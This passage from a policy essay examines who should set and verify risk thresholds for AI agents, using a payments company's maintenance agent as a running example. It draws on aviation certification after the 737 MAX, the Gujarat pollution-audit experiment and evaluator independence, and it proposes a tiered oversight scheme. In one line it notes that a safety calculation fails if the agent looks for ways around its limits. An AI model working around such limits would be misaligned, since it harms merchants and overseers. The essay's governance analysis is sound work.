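| Developer | Knows the model, but not the customer's servers | Low, because it earns money from release | Days | Weak |
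| Deployer | Knows the servers, permissions and staff | Low, because promotion saves it money | Hours | Weak |
| Standards body | Combines the experience of many firms | Mixed, because most of its experts work for firms that will use the standard | Years | Weak |
| Sector regulator, such as the authority that licenses payments companies | Knows what an outage does to merchants, but less about AI | Fairly high, unless it grows too close to the firms | Days for an order, often years for a rule | Strong, if a legislature gave it the task |
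| National AI agency | Knows models and may see classified intelligence, but knows little about payments | Fairly high, unless politicians lean on it | Weeks | Strong, if a legislature gave it the task |

The companies do best on speed and worst on independence, and the public bodies do roughly the reverse. The last column matters for setting a threshold but hardly at all for checking whether it has been met, because an assessor who times a rollback needs skill and honesty but no public mandate.

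### Whose risk it is

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the fullest argument about who may set the limit. They would use training compute thresholds, like those in the EU and American laws, only to select models for closer review. Capability thresholds, like OpenAI's High and Critical, are a better guide to danger. A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, it might rule out a model that raises the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

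A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have "more legitimacy and better incentives" to choose that level when the harm falls on people outside the company. The payments company may risk its own fees, but an outage could also leave shoppers unable to pay for petrol, and they had no say in that risk. If regulators don't act, Koessler and colleagues would still rather companies state a limit than leave it unstated.

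Companies have done little to gain this legitimacy by asking the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 0% for how it decides how much risk to tolerate, because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what they would accept. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes developers' thresholds in general as ad hoc, with limited justification.

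The merchants' contract with the payments company is weak evidence that they accepted the risk, because few of them could have known that an agent repairs the servers, and their customers signed nothing. Defenders of voluntary gates could more plausibly object that regulators don't choose thresholds well either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from somebody else, and few had systematically compared costs with benefits. A public mandate gives a regulator the right to set the threshold and gives the public a way to challenge it, but the regulator may still choose badly.

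There is also a practical reason to have one body set the limit for everyone. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many AI organisations judge only the extra risk their own model adds, and they measure it from different starting points. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the starting point includes whatever competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A regulator could fix one starting point for all of them.

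### From an acceptable risk to a test

Koessler and colleagues describe how to turn the value judgement into something an assessor can test. Somebody first sets the risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps how a cause could lead to harm, and use it to find the point where the risk would exceed the threshold.

For the maintenance agent, suppose the payments regulator decides that the chance of a wide outage, one that stops payments for 10,000 merchants for an hour, must not exceed 1 in 100 a year. If the agent makes n changes a year, a share p of them are bad, and a bad change gets past the one-server limit with probability q, the company must show that

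n × p × q ≤ 1/100

At 20 changes a day, n is 7,300. If 1% of changes are bad, the one-server limit can fail at most once in 7,300 bad changes. If the agent improves and only 0.1% are bad, the limit can fail once in 730. This part doesn't require a public mandate, and the company's engineers would probably do it better than the regulator's.

The regulator uses its judgement to choose the 1 in 100 figure and to define a wide outage. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs in setting such a number: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of reducing the risk, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. British nuclear regulators handle the cost of safety by setting two limits. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, under a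 principle common in British safety law, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

Decisions about uncertainty are harder to reserve for the regulator. Suppose tests show only that between 0.5% and 2% of the agent's changes are bad. An assessor who uses 2% will require a one-server limit that fails at most once in 14,600 bad changes, while one who uses 0.5% will accept one failure in 3,650. This choice determines whether the uncertainty burdens merchants or the company, so the regulator should state which end of the range to use.

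Like the SIL calculation for industrial safety systems, this one no longer holds if the agent looks for ways around the limit. Analysts also have so little data on past harm from frontier models that Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should, for now, inform decisions but not determine them. They want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that any threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure.

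Koessler and colleagues add that a company facing a risk threshold has a reason to produce low risk estimates. To catch this, the regulator may need to produce its own estimates, which takes staff and expertise. Aviation regulators have long had this problem and have mostly dealt with it by delegating the checks.

### What the FAA left to Boeing

The FAA lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), Congress had encouraged the agency to delegate, and a 2018 law directed it to make full use of this power. Boeing had a unit of such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017.

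The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It took its readings from one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

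An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not have a complete picture of Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the software it was approving, until after the first crash. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS error in about four seconds, although its own simulator testing had produced a response of more than 10 seconds. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing never told the FAA or its customers about this result, because the rules didn't require it to. Congressional investigators also concluded, in preliminary findings quoted by Good Morning America, that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training.

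The watchdog found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, treats this as the most damning fact, since two of the planes crashed within five months even though the aircraft complied with the rules. It blames "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the company it is supposed to oversee. The head of the FAA admitted there was room for improvement but denied that the system was broken.

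Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in a December 2020 law. Under two of the main changes, summarised in AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, the FAA must approve each delegated employee itself and appoint safety advisers to work with them throughout certification. The law also forbids undue pressure on these employees, requires manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, and repeals two of the 2018 provisions that had directed the FAA to speed up.

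The payments company could repeat Boeing's mistakes on a smaller scale. The engineer who signs off the maintenance agent might report to the head of operations, who wants it promoted. The company might describe the move to tier 3 as a minor update. It might send the regulator only the successful rollback drill and withhold the two that failed. A rule for agents should therefore require the company to submit failed tests as well as successful ones, and let the regulator challenge the tier the company chose.

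### Auditors in Gujarat

Hiring an outside auditor may not solve the problem, because most auditors depend on the company they audit for their next contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of changing this arrangement. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay a certified auditor to measure their pollution each year.

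Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to collect and analyse the samples properly, so some auditors probably never took the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

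- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system made a false report of this kind 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new one. The incentives therefore mattered more than how honest the auditors were to begin with.

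Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think these plants cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to reach the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. Honest audits might have changed much less if the regulator had been unable to close a plant or cut off its electricity.

Since the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who needed to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

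Even so, this is the best evidence available on evaluators that AI companies choose and pay, and it is discouraging. California's registration law for AI auditors shares some protections with Gujarat's old system, including the power to remove an auditor who breaks the rules. It also lets the company choose and pay its auditor, as the White House accord does.

Repeat checks would be harder for AI agents than for factory waste water. Two teams that sample the same factory's water within a couple of weeks should get similar readings, but two honest assessors can easily disagree about an agent that scores near the pass mark. If a regulator tied assessors' pay to agreement, it would penalize some of them for bad luck. It could still repeat the checks that give a clear answer, such as whether the agent's credentials can change permissions or whether a rollback lost a payment.

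### How AI evaluators work in 2026

NPR interviewed AI evaluators shortly after the companies signed the accord. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that no common rules govern how evaluators work with AI companies or what their reports must contain. Several organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions on matters such as access and conflicts of interest.

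One of these disclosures concerns GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to examine Astra for five working days before release. It reduced the scope of its assessment, then got four working days. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI first released Astra about 19 working days after publicly warning about it, so a full evaluation that began with the warning would hardly have delayed the launch.

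Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Payment is only one way an evaluator can depend on the companies it checks. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. But it discloses that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some of their staff, and some people on the investigation had close personal relationships with company employees. A central pool of money, as in Gujarat, would do little to make an evaluator like METR more independent,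 because a company could still refuse it access next time. A law would have to guarantee access and time as well as the fee.

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in offering access to outside evaluators. In September 2026 it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Embedded evaluators will probably learn far more than SecureBio could in four days, but it is unclear whether they will report findings that could damage their employer's partnership with Anthropic.

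Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult because there are so few. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and people with the right skills have often worked with the companies they assess. If a law suddenly required thousands of audits, many would be poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that badly chosen audit triggers could encourage auditors to "churn out" low-quality audits. The shortage is less serious for the maintenance agent, because ordinary software auditors could learn to run a rollback drill.

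### Clearances and staff

Even fully independent private evaluators can't do some tests. Judging whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work may require information that governments keep secret. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence on hostile groups and on society's weak points. Rep. Josh Gottheimer argues for compulsory review by the National Security Agency partly because outside testers lack security clearances.

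The usual objection to relying on agencies is that they lack staff and fall behind, and the 737 MAX case supports it. In February 2021, after Congress had tightened the law, the Transportation Department's watchdog found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's delegated employees and was struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Gottheimer has a similar concern about CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. MeriTalk reports that he urged Congress to make sure it has enough people and money to help defend hospitals, water systems and power grids. Under his own bill, the American AI Security Act, an understaffed agency that missed its deadline would not hold up any deployment.

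Agencies can adapt faster when the law lets them. The FAA can write "special conditions" for a single aircraft design when it has a feature that existing rules don't cover. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FAA has relied on these conditions more as flight software has changed. But somebody at the agency has to understand the feature first, and nobody there fully understood MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. A shortage of staff who can do this is therefore a good reason to give public testers only the work that others can't do, such as tests that need secret information and repeat checks on private assessors.

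### Who does what at each tier

Aviation already varies who writes the rules according to what could go wrong. As the Congressional Research Service described the system in 2021, airliners had to meet detailed government regulations, small recreational aircraft could follow industry consensus standards, and the FAA did not certify the lightest aircraft at all. A similar arrangement for the maintenance agent might look like this:

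| Tier | Who decides the acceptable risk | Who writes the test | Who checks | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reads logs | The company | The company | A colleague who did not work on the agent | The company |
| 2, drafts changes | The company | The company, with a published standard as a guide | Another department, which also reads the approval log | The company |
| 3, applies reversible changes | The payments regulator | A standards body | An outside assessor whom the regulator assigns | The company at once, or the regulator by order |
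| 4, works unsupervised | The payments regulator | A standards body, with special conditions from the regulator | An assigned assessor, and the regulator's own staff | The same, and the regulator must approve first if a failure could halt payments nationwide |

The choice of checkers roughly follows IEC 61508's rule that new technology needs a more independent assessor. The rows for tiers 3 and 4 would apply only to companies whose failure could harm many people outside the company, so a firm that serves one small shop could keep the tier 2 arrangement throughout.

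At tier 3, companies would pay a levy into a fund from which the regulator would pay assessors a flat fee. The regulator could choose the assessors from a list of approved organisations, such as the private verifiers that California plans to recognise. Its own staff would make unannounced visits to one company in five to repeat the clear-cut checks. Some of these visits should be to companies that claim to be at tier 2, because an agent whose drafts nobody reads is at tier 3. Once the assessor had signed off, the company could promote the agent without waiting for the regulator.

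The developer would keep its own safeguards for the model, and a national AI agency would test whether the model can help with weapons and cyberattacks. Neither would decide what the payments company lets the agent do. The agency would tell deployers whether it had completed its tests. The voluntary federal review doesn't require anyone to give deployers that information.

Supporters of voluntary gates would accept the first two rows but object to the assigned assessor. They would argue that the company knows its servers better than an outsider chosen by the regulator, and that giving outsiders access to live payment systems creates a security risk. The assessor could avoid most of that risk by working on a copy of the system, but would eventually have to test the limit on the live system to know whether it works. Supporters would also dislike the levy, because careful companies would have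 to pay it on account of careless ones.

Supporters of standards and certification would welcome the standards body's role but probably object to the regulator assigning assessors, because certifiers compete partly on expertise and a company with an unusual system may need a particular one. The regulator could let a company reject one assessor for a stated reason, though each rejection would bring back a little of the shopping around that corrupted Gujarat's audits. Some supporters would also want the committee to set the acceptable risk, since its members understand the technology. Hadfield and Clark's "democratic deficit" is a strong argument against that.

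Those who want gates written into law would say that this arrangement trusts the company too much. The company can promote its agent to tier 3 once a private assessor signs off, and government inspectors might not visit for years. Critics might demand prior government approval at tier 3 too, which would slow repairs and require many more public inspectors. They would have a stronger objection to the first two rows, where the company alone decides how to classify its agent unless an inspector happens to visit, a freedom similar to Boeing's when it classified MCAS.
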